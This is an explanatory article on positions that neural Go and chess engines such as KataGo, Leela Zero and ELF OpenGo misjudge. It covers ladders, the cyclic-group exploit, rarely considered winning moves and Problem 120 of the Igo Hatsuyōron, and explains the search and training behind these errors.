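# Positions that neural chess and Go engines misjudge, apart from cyclic groups in Go

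## How neural chess and Go engines choose moves, and how their errors are found

Neural chess and Go engines choose moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Most strong engines follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so much of the research on its weaknesses uses open-source engines built the same way. For Go these are mainly KataGo, written by David Wu, and the older Leela Zero. For chess there is Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0. Stockfish, the other leading chess engine, comes from an older tradition of search but now also uses a neural network to evaluate positions.

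These engines are much stronger than people. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, did beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin started with a two-stone handicap (in effect, free moves at the beginning). He also had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's thinking time, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026).

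### The network and its training

The network takes a board position as input and produces two outputs. One is a probability for every legal move, and the part that produces it goes by the name of policy network. The probability it gives a move before any search is that move's prior. The other output, from the value network, is a single number that estimates the expected result of the game. In AlphaZero's chess this runs from −1 for a certain loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a certain win. (Strictly speaking there is only one network, with two outputs, but the two names are standard and convenient.)

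All of this comes from self-play, meaning training on games the engine plays against itself. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, set out the procedure. The network starts with random parameters. The engine plays a game, running a search before each move, and stores two things for every position: π, the share of the search that each move received, and z, the final result of the game. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

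(z − v)² − Σ π·log p

where v is the value network's estimate, p is the policy network's probability for a move, and the sum runs over the legal moves. The left-hand term shrinks as the value estimate approaches the actual result. The right-hand term shrinks as the policy network's probabilities approach the distribution that the search arrived at. For variety, AlphaZero draws the first 30 moves of each training game partly at random, favouring the moves that the search examined most.

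In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes training as a feedback loop. The network plays better with search than alone, so the games show how a somewhat stronger player would move. The network learns to predict that player's moves, which makes the network with search stronger again, and the cycle repeats. In a plain AlphaZero setup, the value output improves more slowly than the policy output and trains on noisier data, because each game gives a lot of information about which moves worked but only one final result.

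The network therefore learns almost entirely from positions that arise in its own games. It has to extrapolate to positions unlike these, which are called out of distribution. Its outputs for them may be accurate or badly wrong, and the training procedure does not test them.

### The search

AlphaZero-style engines look ahead with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores lines of play one at a time and stores them in a tree. Each pass is called a simulation, though the literature also uses playout, rollout, visit and node more or less interchangeably. A simulation starts from the position on the board and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network estimates that position's value, and the search adds the position to the tree and updates the running average of every move on the path to it. When the simulations run out,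 the engine plays the move it simulated most often from the position on the board.

What matters most for this subject is how a simulation picks its way down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest

Q + C·P·√N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value returned by earlier simulations through this move, from the point of view of the player about to move. P is the move's prior. N counts all the simulations that have passed through the position so far, and n counts those that continued with this move. C sets the weight of exploration. The score is therefore the average result so far plus a bonus, which is large for moves that the policy network favours and the search has not yet examined much. In AlphaZero, C rises slowly during a long search. Zahavy and colleagues give it as log((1 + N + c_base)/c_base) + c_init, where c_base and c_init are fixed settings. A constant C of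 1.5 is close enough for an example.

Take a position in which the policy network gives one move a prior of 0.9 and another a prior of 0.001, and suppose that their Q values are equal. After 50 simulations, 49 of them on the favourite, the favourite's bonus is 1.5 × 0.9 × √50 / 50, or about 0.19. The untried move has 1.5 × 0.001 × √50 / 1, about 0.011. The search goes on with the favourite. Now suppose that 1,600 simulations have gone by and all but one went to the favourite. Its bonus has dropped to about 0.034, while the neglected move's has climbed to 0.06, so the search tries the neglected move at last. (In fact it would have done so sooner. With equal Q, the factor C√N cancels, and the balance tips once 1 + n for the favourite exceeds the ratio of the two priors, which is 900.)

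The result in this example depends heavily on the assumption of equal Q. An untried move has no results to average, so the programmer must choose a starting value. AlphaZero uses 0, but other engines choose differently. With a starting value of 0, the example describes a balanced position, where the favoured move also averages 0. If the favoured move averages 0.1 instead, the search runs roughly 6,100 simulations before trying the other move. At 0.5 it runs about 113,000, and at −0.1 only about 130. Under this rule, an engine is therefore slowest to find a neglected move when the move it already favours looks good, even if the neglected move wins outright.

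The first simulation through a move returns only the value network's estimate of the resulting position. If that estimate is low, the move's Q falls and the search goes back to other moves for a while, even if looking three moves further would have shown why the move was good.

Search corrects many of the network's mistakes. Zahavy and colleagues put AlphaZero's policy network, playing without search, about 1,000 Elo points below the full program, a gap that gives the weaker side an expected score of about 0.3%. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that KataGo's network without search plays like one of the top 100 players in Europe, and that 512 simulations a move make it superhuman. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) later estimated in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that 64 simulations are enough. Reports of a failure should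 therefore include the size of the search. A blunder at one simulation is evidence about the network, and many such blunders disappear with another second of computing, but one that persists at thousands of simulations is a failure of the whole engine.

### Enough Go to follow the examples

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, normally 19×19, and stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones from the board. A group with only one liberty is in atari.

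A player may not normally place a stone that has no liberties unless the move captures something. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is therefore permanently safe, or alive, because the opponent would need to fill both at once. A dead group is one that its owner can no longer save, even if it is still on the board. When two groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, they are in a capturing race, which the group with more liberties usually wins.

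Some captures would allow an immediate recapture that restores the previous position, and the players could go on like that for ever. This is a ko, and the ko rule forbids the instant recapture. Most rule sets go further and have a superko rule against repeating any earlier board position. (In one version, the repetition counts only if the same player is to move.)

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side counts its stones plus its territory, the empty points that only its own stones surround. White gets extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. Before counting, people usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Computer Go often uses the Tromp–Taylor rules, which have no such step, and Wang and colleagues used them in their experiments with KataGo. Under these rules, every stone still on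 the board counts as alive, so a hopeless enemy stone inside a large territory can stop the empty points around it from counting for the territory's owner.

### The cyclic exploit

The best-known failure of these engines, and a natural comparison for the others, involves a group that closes into a loop. Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. The program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges which stones are alive and does nothing to save the ring until the capture is unavoidable. The program won 77.6% of games against KataGo at 2,048 simulations a move, and a version trained for longer still won 72% at ten million. It otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, reproduced several versions of the exploit by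 hand. Tseng and colleagues remark that the defence is easy to explain to a novice. Leela Zero and at least four other strong Go engines share the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and newly trained attackers broke all of them, still by using loops. KataGo's own training has included hand-made cyclic positions since December 2022, at first in 0.08% of its games and later in a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original attacker, but a new one won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations a move. The researchers also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of training against successive attackers. The last of these attackers won 42% of games at the same search size, and took about a quarter as much computing to train as the defended engine. Another attacker took less than 5% as much and won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the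 defence gave some protection. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A retrained attacker beat that engine in 78% of games, again at 65,536 simulations.

Ju, Wu and colleagues got a better result in 2025 by alternating convolutional and transformer layers, as described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Starting from 24 positions with a loop already on the board, their network lost to the original attacker 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. However, they did not train a new attacker against it, and newly trained attackers had beaten the earlier defences. KataGo itself now has a transformer network, and AI Sensei, in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*,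 reports fewer misreads in complicated fights but does not mention loops in particular. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the formerly troublesome positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is unsolved. In August 2026 Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best engines with messy, deliberately weak-looking play, even after giving the engine nine handicap stones. The report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), does not mention loops. But Ke said that researchers set a very weak program against a strong one and people then copied the method, which fits the cyclic exploit well.

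### Showing that a superhuman engine is wrong

An amateur who disagrees with KataGo about a position is nearly always mistaken, so the disagreement is weak evidence that the engine is wrong. A lost game can be better evidence. If an engine rates its position as almost certainly won and then loses to a program that amateurs can beat, it has made a mistake somewhere. But the result does not show where the mistake occurred, and many of the relevant positions never come up in a game played to the end.

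Researchers often check an engine's moves against a stronger engine or against the same engine with a much larger search. Wang and colleagues mention a study that compared KataGo at 50 simulations or fewer with KataGo at 800. When the two searches disagree, the larger one is very probably right, but their agreement is weak evidence that a move is sound, because searches that use the same network may well make the same mistake. Even at ten million simulations, KataGo lost to the cyclic exploit in most of its games, so even that search would be an unreliable check on KataGo at 500. This method is therefore likely to miss some errors, specifically those that more search does not correct.

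Human judgement can help identify these errors. Recognising that a move works is far easier than finding it, so a person who is shown the right move can often confirm it by following a short line of play to its end. A person can also play the move against the engine. If the engine's rating reverses a few moves later without any further mistake by the side it favoured, the earlier rating was wrong, judged by the engine's own later rating. Zahavy and colleagues note that people can solve most of a collection of chess puzzles that strong engines fail, despite being weaker players overall. Tseng and colleagues included a human standard in their definition of robustness, which requires that no opponent be able to push an engine into a game-losing blunder that a person would avoid.

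The method works only if people can read the position. Generations of human analysts failed to correctly solve Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s. The problem fills the whole board and depends on a huge group that is in atari but that the opponent should not capture yet. Wu told Go Magic that ordinary Go engines are "basically hopeless" at it. He trained a version of KataGo on this one position for a week, and it found moves that were not in the published analysis. Enthusiasts continued the work for months, and the current view differs from that of ten years ago on both the winner and the margin.

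A chess tablebase lists the exact result, with best play, of every position with up to a certain small number of pieces. Its makers start from finished positions, such as checkmates, and work backwards move by move until they have covered all the rest. Researchers can use a tablebase to check automatically, across millions of endgame positions, whether an engine's moves keep the best available result. The engine's evaluations are a little harder to check than its moves. The true value of a position is a win, a draw or a loss, so an estimate of 70% expresses uncertainty and is not simply right or wrong.

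Go has nothing comparable for boards of a useful size. Wu believes that the largest board with a rigorous solution is 5×5 or perhaps 5×6. He ran months of computation on 7×7 and 8×8 boards and describes the results as a very strong engine's guess at perfect play. On 9×9, KataGo's evaluations of many side lines remained doubtful even with a network trained specially for that board.

Comparing an engine's ratings of two positions that must have the same value can sometimes prove an error without anyone knowing that value. Rotating a Go board by 90 degrees produces such a pair. In chess, one way to produce a pair is to swap the colours, flip the board to match and give the move to the other side. If an engine gives one position a 90% chance of winning and the other 30%, at least one rating is wrong by 30 points or more, because the larger error must be at least half the gap. This check requires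 no outside judge or database, and it works on positions too complicated for people to judge. The result depends on what is tested, since an engine can average out the differences. KataGo, for example, by default averages its policy network's predictions over the symmetries of the board. The check also doesn't show which rating is wrong, and it won't detect an error if the engine misjudges a loop of stones and its mirror image by the same amount.

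## Ladders in Go

A ladder is a sequence in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, giving atari with every move. Beginners usually learn about ladders in their first few lessons. The diagram shows part of a larger board. O is White, X is Black, and the numbers show the order of moves, starting with White.

```
.  .  .  7  .  .
.  .  3  6  8  9
.  O  2  4  5  .
.  O  X  1  .  .
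.  .  O  .  .  .
```

The black stone starts with two liberties, and White 1 takes one of them. Black 2 extends to the other, forming a two-stone group that again has two liberties. White 3 takes one, Black 4 extends to the other, and the pattern repeats. Black must extend or lose the group, and White must give atari from the correct side every time. If White had played 3 at the point marked 4, Black could have extended upwards and had three liberties, too many for White's next move to give atari.

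The pattern repeats every four moves, one point further along the diagonal, so a ladder that crosses the whole board takes about 60 moves. At the edge Black runs out of room, and White captures the entire chain. But if a black stone, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path, the chain connects to it, gains a third liberty and escapes. White is then in serious trouble, because the chasing stones have many weak points and Black can often threaten two at once. A ladder breaker can make White's otherwise excellent first move a terrible one even from a dozen points away, with only empty board in between.

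Once the pattern is clear, a person can usually see this by looking along the diagonal to check whose stone comes first, without working through 60 moves. This takes minutes to learn. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero and its first Go program to learn from self-play alone, learned ladders only late in its training. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *ELF OpenGo*, using Facebook's open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go.

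Ladders are hard to learn partly because starting one helps only a player who can finish it. Starting a ladder is a bad idea for a program that has just begun self-play, because the program moves almost at random, and one atari from the wrong side lets the group escape and leaves the chaser worse off than before.

The search also handles ladders poorly. Facebook AI (2019), announcing the ELF OpenGo results, pointed out that even if each correct move is very probable, a long run of them is not. At 90% a move, the chance of playing 60 moves without an error is about 0.2%, and at 99% it is only 55%. AlphaZero's search does not draw its moves at random, so this calculation is a rough estimate at best. But the search does divide its simulations among the alternatives at each position, and it needs at least 60 simulations down a single line to reach the end of a 60-move ladder. It also has to repeat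 this work in every branch where the ladder matters, because what it finds in one branch does not carry over to the others.

### The ELF OpenGo tests

Tian and colleagues tracked the engine's ladder play through a complete training run, in which the network trained on 1.5 million minibatches of 2,048 positions each and the engine played about 20 million games against itself. They took 100 games with ladders that an earlier prototype had played on a public server for Go programs, extracted the decisive position from each, and made eight versions of it by rotation and reflection. They measured how often the engine chose a mistaken move at different stages of its training, first with 1,600 simulations per move and then with 6,400.

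The mistake rate went up and down throughout the run. The researchers twice cut the learning rate, which sets how far each minibatch can change the network, to a tenth of its previous value. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate stayed constant, got worse after each cut, and then recovered. The larger search generally made fewer mistakes, but mistakes remained even late in training. (The rate applies to positions chosen because a ladder decided them. It is not an estimate of how often the engine went wrong in ordinary games.)

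Tian and colleagues do not explain the setbacks. Leela Zero's early networks had similar ones, according to a contributor to the forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, who suspected that each network's bias for or against ladders depended on whether more of them had succeeded or failed in its recent training games. If so, the network had learned something closer to a general bias than a way to tell working ladders from broken ones. A remark by Uberdude, a British 4-dan amateur, in xela's thread *How LZ reads out ladders* on the same forum also supports this. At one stage Leela Zero tended to judge that ladders worked and ELF OpenGo tended to judge that they were broken, so the two engines made mistakes in opposite kinds of position.

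Despite its weakness with ladders, the ELF OpenGo prototype won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, including Shin Jin-seo, playing each of them five times. It had up to 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 simulations, and its opponents had no time limit. In some games the engine's evaluation suddenly dropped, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained the advantage in those games but could not hold it. *Elf OpenGo paper released* describes Uberdude's later analysis of one of these games. The first published ELF network still favoured running from a ladder that worked, while the second mostly rejected the move after a few thousand simulations, though its evaluation fluctuated briefly before then.

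An engine can therefore be superhuman overall and still be unreliable at ladders, a tactic that beginners learn. For the same reason, self-play does little to teach the engine to read ladders properly, at least once the copies of itself that it plays against misjudge the same ones.

### How far information travels through the network

Tian and colleagues suspected that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders (a built-in tendency towards the right kind of solution) and memorise particular situations instead. Facebook AI said that each extra length of ladder probably needed its own training.

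One possible problem with the structure is easy to check. A standard convolutional layer in these networks computes a new value for each point on the board from the old values at that point and its eight neighbours. Information therefore moves at most one point per layer, counting a diagonal step as one. The layers come in residual blocks, each of which contains two convolutional layers and adds its result to what came in. With one more layer at the start, a network of n blocks has a reach of

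2n + 1 points.

Opposite corners of a 19×19 board are 18 steps apart. Five blocks reach 11 points, so the convolutional part of a five-block network cannot connect one end of a long ladder with the other. Nine blocks are enough, with a reach of 19, and ELF OpenGo's 20 blocks reach 41. (The output layers can combine information from the whole board, so a small network isn't completely cut off from the far side. But they come too late to trace a path across it.)

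So distance alone cannot explain ELF OpenGo's mistakes. But reach is only an upper limit on how far information can travel. The network may not have learned to send information about a distant stone across the board, or to use it.

xela, an Australian 3-dan amateur, tested this by giving seven Leela Zero networks of different sizes the same positions, with 2,000 simulations each. In one position White could start a working ladder. In another, with the same stones in the lower left, a black stone 12 rows up broke the ladder, and starting it was a mistake. The table shows the prior that each network gave to the ladder move in both positions, followed by what the search did when the ladder was broken.

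| Network | Blocks | Reach (points) | Prior, working ladder | Prior, broken ladder | Simulations on the broken ladder | Engine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 11 | 28% | 29% | 239 | avoids it |
| 57 | 5 | 11 | 54% | 57% | 494 | avoids it |
| 91 | 6 | 13 | 53% | 54% | 494 | avoids it |
| 116 | 10 | 21 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | plays it |
| 157 | 15 | 31 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | plays it |
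| 173 | 20 | 41 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | plays it |
| 258 | 40 | 81 | 97% | 3% | 4 | avoids it |

The first six networks gave the move practically the same prior whether the ladder worked or not. The reach calculation predicts this for the two networks with five blocks, since the breaker was one point beyond their reach. The networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks had more than enough reach, but their priors distinguished the two cases no better, and they were the only ones to play the broken ladder.

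### Why the larger networks did worse

The small networks avoided the mistake by searching. Network 57 needed a little over 500 simulations to play the ladder out and find that another move was better. Network 116 stopped following the ladder too early. After White's first atari, it gave Black's escape a prior of only 6%, behind two moves in distant corners at 40% and 31%. The escape received 34 simulations, which followed the ladder partway up the board to a position that the value network rated 79% for White, although the breaker was still there and White was about to be in trouble. The search then went back to other moves.

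The engine made this mistake because the policy network gave the refutation a low prior and the value network misjudged the position that the few remaining simulations reached. It might have avoided the mistake if either network had been right or less confident. xela describes network 116 as stuck at a local maximum, good enough to rule out moves quickly but not to detect the ladder breaker. Since most attempts to escape a ladder fail, getting better at ladders in general seems to have made the engine worse at this one.

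More search is not a dependable cure. In the position with the working ladder, network 45's first choice before searching was the correct move. The search then talked it out of it, because many of the continuations it examined contained ataris from the wrong side. xela let it run for a million simulations. The correct move got 13,831 of them and ended at 35.4% for White, while an inferior one got 967,909 and ended at 37.5%. (Even so, by that stage Leela Zero had trained on about 1.5 million games and could challenge dan-level amateurs, people who are well past the beginner stage.)

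The value network's rating can also stay wrong until late in a ladder. Near the far end of the working ladder, network 91 still rated a position at 69% for Black. After one more white move, it rated the position at 100% for White.

Network 258 gave a prior of 97% to the working ladder and 3% to the broken one, but this may not show that it could read ladders, because xela's two positions also differed in other ways, including the colours of stones in other corners. Uberdude pointed out that the network might have associated a black stone in the top right with a bad ladder, and proposed shifting the stone one point at a time to see whether the prior changed when the ladder started or stopped working.

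A slightly later network, number 266, did fail in a variation on the same position. Another forum member, ez4u, started the ladder for White and then had Black place a stone in the top right, on the ladder's path. White needed to deal with the threatened escape, most simply by capturing the stone in the ladder, but the engine preferred to answer locally in the top right. Only three of the 1.3 million simulations of that answer tested Black's escape. The engine was able to read the ladder once ez4u played the escape, and its estimate of White's winning chances fell within 2,000 simulations.

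### What Leela Zero learned instead of reading

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du dealt with Uberdude's objection by using pairs of boards with the same ladder, one with a breaker and one without. Du tested Leela Zero's most capable 40-block network without search. Over 50 pairs, the geometric mean of the prior probability for the move that continued the ladder was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The locations of the ladder and the breaker varied, so the network had learned more than a fact about one corner.

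Du then looked for the part of the network responsible, using a method called activation patching. Each block holds 256 channels, which are grids with one number for every point on the board. Du ran the network on the board without a breaker, but replaced some of these numbers with the ones from the board with a breaker. If the output did not change, the replaced numbers did not matter. If it changed to match the other board, they accounted for the entire difference. On a scale from 0% to 100%, the effect is

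(patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

where each term is the logarithm of the ladder move's prior.

Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, compared with 15.7% for the next most important channel. So 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers across the 40 blocks nearly determined the network's judgement of the ladder. They did so about as early as possible, given how fast information travels through the network. In Du's example, the breaker could not affect the ladder move until at least four blocks had passed, and by then the channel already differed greatly between the two boards.

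This is too early for the network to be playing the ladder out internally, move by move. Du found channels whose patterns looked like that, but patching showed that they had no causal role. The network appears to use a quick rule based on stones along the diagonal. Channel 118 does not depend on a ladder being there. When Du moved a stone so that the ladder disappeared, the policy network's output changed completely but the channel hardly changed.

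As one would expect of a pattern-based rule, it was much less accurate when the ladder was shorter or longer than the two starting lengths in Du's main dataset. Du attributes this to the training games, in which long ladders are rare because strong players almost never play them out. The same filtering probably affects the rest of the sequence. xela noticed that even when a network gave Black's first escape move a very low prior, it often strongly favoured continuing once the escape had begun. A strong engine seldom runs from a ladder unless the escape works, so in its training games a group that has started running usually should keep running. As the engine improves, those games include fewer bad ladders played to the end.

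Du's results therefore support part of what Tian and colleagues suspected. A convolutional network can learn to recognise simple ladder breakers and apply the rule in different places, because a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every point. But this structure doesn't carry the rule over to other directions, so Leela Zero had to learn a separate mechanism for each of the four diagonals from examples. A person who understands one ladder can apply the same idea in any direction and to ladders of any length.

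Ju and colleagues tested the effect of network structure more directly, using the same two kinds of network they tried against the cyclic exploit. They froze each network after training and trained only a small extra output to predict whether a group would escape from a ladder, so its accuracy depended on the information the network had already extracted. On 166,500 ladders from human games, half of them escapes, it was right 59.15% of the time with ten convolutional blocks and 80.01% when three of the ten were transformer blocks. Uncertain answers counted as wrong, so 59.15% somewhat understates how well the first network did. Ten convolutional blocks have a reach of 21 points, which is enough for any ladder, but adding transformer blocks, which relate distant points directly, still helped a great deal. Both networks learned from human games, where people also avoid playing out bad ladders,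 so the structure made a difference even with the same examples.

### KataGo's ladder inputs

KataGo avoids much of the problem by having an ordinary program read the ladders. Nearly every move in a ladder is forced, so a simple conventional search can follow it to the end. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) lists four ladder inputs among the 18 grids that describe the board to the network. Three mark the stones that a ladder can capture in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier. The fourth marks the points where a move would catch enemy stones in a ladder. These inputs give the network the result at the relevant points, however far the ladder runs.

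The original AlphaGo also received the result of a ladder search, according to *Deep learning and ladder blindness*. AlphaGo Zero dropped this input in order to learn from the rules alone, and Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo did the same. Their trouble with ladders was in this sense a consequence of that choice, and their developers knew how to avoid it.

It is hard to say how much the ladder inputs improve KataGo's play, because Wu did not remove them alone. The version Wu trained without them also lacked every other feature specific to Go, including counts of liberties and information about permanently safe areas. After about two days of training, it was rated 1168 Elo, against 1329 for the full version, and had needed about 1.55 times as much computing to reach that rating. An overall rating is also a poor measure of how well an engine handles ladders, as ELF OpenGo's record against professionals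 shows.

In xela's thread, ez4u gave KataGo, with a network of only 15 blocks, the position that Leela Zero's network 266 had misjudged. KataGo handled it correctly within 252 simulations and used only three of them on the mistaken local answer. This is one position, and KataGo differs from Leela Zero in more than its ladder inputs. For instance, some of its layers take averages and maximums over the whole board and pass them back to every point. But an average does not record where a stone is, so these layers seem unlikely to explain the difference. The ladder inputs seem a very natural explanation.

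The inputs describe ladders possible in the position the network is evaluating. A strong player also has to think about ladders that might arise several moves later, and about moves elsewhere that would make them work or fail. Mike Novack, another contributor to *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, argues that this is the harder problem and that weaker human players don't see it at all. KataGo recomputes the inputs for each position its network evaluates, so it will recognise such a ladder only if its search reaches a position where the ladder is possible.

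*KataGo Ladder Blindness*, a December 2021 forum post by sunshower, reports a position in which KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network chose a losing move after more than 500,000 simulations. The move depended on a ladder a few moves later that did not work. The user had first seen the mistake about six months earlier, and further training had not removed it. An older KataGo network had no difficulty with the position. Wu replied that the engine was misreading a deep tactic that broke the ladder, which he distinguished from a true blind spot, and said he would see whether the position could be useful in training. The distinction is reasonable, because the obstacle was not a stone already visible on the diagonal, but it made no difference to anyone relying on the analysis.

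A correct ladder input can also mislead an engine. Lee Sedol, the champion whom AlphaGo beat in 2016, once played out a ladder he knew was broken and came out ahead, because the forcing moves helped him on the other side of the board. An engine that has learned to avoid broken ladders will probably give such a move a low prior and search it less. These exceptions are so rare that the input is almost certainly still worth including.

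KataGo's newer transformer networks may need less help with ladders, since transformer blocks greatly improved ladder recognition in Ju and colleagues' work, but AI Sensei's announcement of the change includes no ladder results. Ordinary ladders have not been a practical problem for KataGo for years because of its ladder inputs. The ladders to test are those like sunshower's, which are still several moves away and whose breaking stone is not yet on the board.

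## Winning moves the network hardly considers

KataGo has also missed good moves in positions without ladders. Its training-methods documentation shows three positions in which an older 40-block network gave the correct move a prior of 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%. If the move with the highest prior in the last position had a prior of 90%, and the two moves looked equally good, the search would need about 11,000 simulations before it tried the correct one.

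An engine can miss a winning move because its search never examines it, or because the search examines it but misjudges the result. The cause is usually clear from the simulation counts. But the two causes overlap, since a search often misjudges a good move because it has overlooked a later move that makes the first one work.

Training can push the prior of a good move towards zero. If the search keeps undervaluing a tactic, the next network gives it a lower prior and the next search examines it even less. This also happens to moves that the search doesn't misjudge. If a move is exactly as good as the one with the highest prior but has a prior of 0.05%, a search of 1,000 simulations will normally never reach it, and the network is then trained to give it a probability of zero.

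Many of these moves are hard for people too. Researchers have found some by giving engines famous tesuji problems (a tesuji is a brilliant tactical move). *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) argues that failures on such problems should not count as adversarial examples, because the engine's losing play still looks reasonable to amateurs who know the answer. A user describes a more embarrassing case in the forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* In a handicap game, Leela Zero rated its chances as high as 90% and favored giving atari by filling one of its own liberties. This allowed the opponent to make use of a dead stone, and Leela Zero did not find the danger in 10,000 simulations.

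### Problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyōron

The most thoroughly studied case is Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*. Inoue Dōsetsu Inseki, the head of a leading Japanese Go school, compiled the book in 1713 for his best students. It gives a full-board position with only the note that it is Black's turn. People now understand the task as finding the best play for both sides and the final score.

The huge group in atari contains more than a dozen stones, in a very rare formation called a hanezeki. Capturing it at the wrong moment loses a race between large groups, even though the capture looks easy, and urgent because the stones cut enemy groups apart. The players therefore have to fight elsewhere until one of them is forced to capture. Some early choices can affect play up to 100 moves later. The professional Fujisawa Hideyuki and his study group spent 1,000 hours on the problem, and three amateurs,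 Thomas Redecker, Harry Fearnley and Joachim Meinhardt, later extended their analysis. By 2019 the best known line gave Black a win by three points.

Wu told Go Magic that a group in atari can nearly always be captured, so an engine trained on ordinary games badly misjudges the hanezeki. Engines of the time also missed many of the key moves because the shapes were unusual, according to Wu's account on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street.

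Redecker's website, Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019), adds a reason more search did not help much. As with ladders, the engine does not apply what it finds in one line to the next, because its network does not change during a search. Redecker compares the engine to a strong player who forgets everything about each line except how much they liked the result.

### A week of training on one position

Wu thought that the engines did badly on Problem 120 mainly because their training had included nothing like it, and that self-play could fix this. He took KataGo's strongest network, which was about as strong as ELF OpenGo, and trained it for another week on 28 GPUs. About 70% of the new self-play games started from Problem 120, and the rest were ordinary games, to keep the network good at normal Go.

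Only about a sixth of the games on the problem began from its initial position. The rest began from later positions, taken from the amateurs' analysis and from lines that KataGo itself preferred early in the week. If every game had begun from the initial position, KataGo would rarely have reached the positions that follow moves with tiny priors, and would have learned little about them. Wu gave the network no information about which moves people considered best.

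He also had to make single points matter, because KataGo trains mostly to win and solving the problem requires the exact score. So for each game he set komi to the value that KataGo currently estimated would make the position even, with a little random variation. A player who gave away one or two points would then often lose.

KataGo spent the first day or two learning the hanezeki. In the middle of the week it preferred a complicated capturing race for Black, and for a while it rated this race so highly that White avoided the hanezeki and accepted a loss of five to ten points elsewhere. Then it found the moves that refute the race. It settled on a guzumi only in the last few days. This is a clumsy-looking move that Redecker had found earlier, and it is worth just a few points.

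KataGo confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found, though not quite independently, since many of its games started from positions in the amateurs' own analysis, very likely including some after the guzumi. Its three new moves in the main line are better evidence that the training worked. *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (Cassandra, 2019) explains one of them, an atari against a single stone at White's 94th move. The atari works only at that moment, and it reduces Black's win from three points to one. With all three new moves, KataGo evaluated the position as a win for White by one or two points, depending partly on the scoring rules.

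In a few lines, the retrained network's initial estimates were still far from its estimates after the line was played out. In others, it needed at least tens of thousands of simulations to settle on what seemed to be the right move. Cassandra adds that it was unreliable at timing forcing moves.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect on ordinary play. In KataGo's *Releases*, Wu writes that he had not tested the network directly in normal games. He expected it to be superhuman but probably weaker than the standard network, though he would not have been very surprised if it were stronger. The ordinary games in the training mix probably helped preserve its ordinary play. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a later network that trained only on 9×9 boards lost the ability to evaluate other sizes.

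A volunteer known as Friday9i later trained a larger network on the problem for 11 months, until February 2022. The network's main line has 205 moves and ends with White ahead by one point. The Igo Hatsuyôron 120 website calls the problem "potentially" solved, and notes that KataGo found this line in less than four months and kept to it for the next seven, despite attempts to make it explore alternatives. This is decent evidence that the line is correct, but training could still have missed a better move if every version of the network undervalued it.

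### How KataGo's main training looks for neglected moves

Training separately on every difficult position would take far too much computation, so KataGo also uses more general methods. Most change either which moves the search tries during self-play or how much the network learns when the search finds something unexpected.

AlphaZero already had one such method, which replaces a quarter of the prior probability at the current position with random noise during self-play. On an empty Go board, this is roughly like choosing 11 of the 361 points at random and giving each an extra 2.5%, so a particular neglected move gets a boost in only about 3% of searches. KataGo spreads half of the noise in this way and gives the other half to moves whose priors, however small, are clearly higher than those of most legal moves. In the position where the correct move had a prior of 0.008%, that move still ranked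 above almost every arbitrary move, so it would probably have benefited. Wu has not confirmed with a controlled training run that this change makes KataGo stronger.

KataGo also flattens the priors slightly before each self-play search. Each search then has to find evidence for a strong preference again, which slows the drift of a move's prior towards zero when another move is about equally good.

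KataGo trains more on positions where the search finds a surprising move. It divides half of the training weight among positions in proportion to how much the search's final distribution of simulations differed from the network's prior. A position in which the search overturned the network's first choice may therefore appear several times in the training data. According to the documentation, this was one of the larger improvements in the 2020 training run. Since 2023, KataGo has also had a second policy output, which trains mainly on positions where the player soon did much better than the network predicted. Using this "optimistic" policy in the search adds about 40 to 90 Elo.

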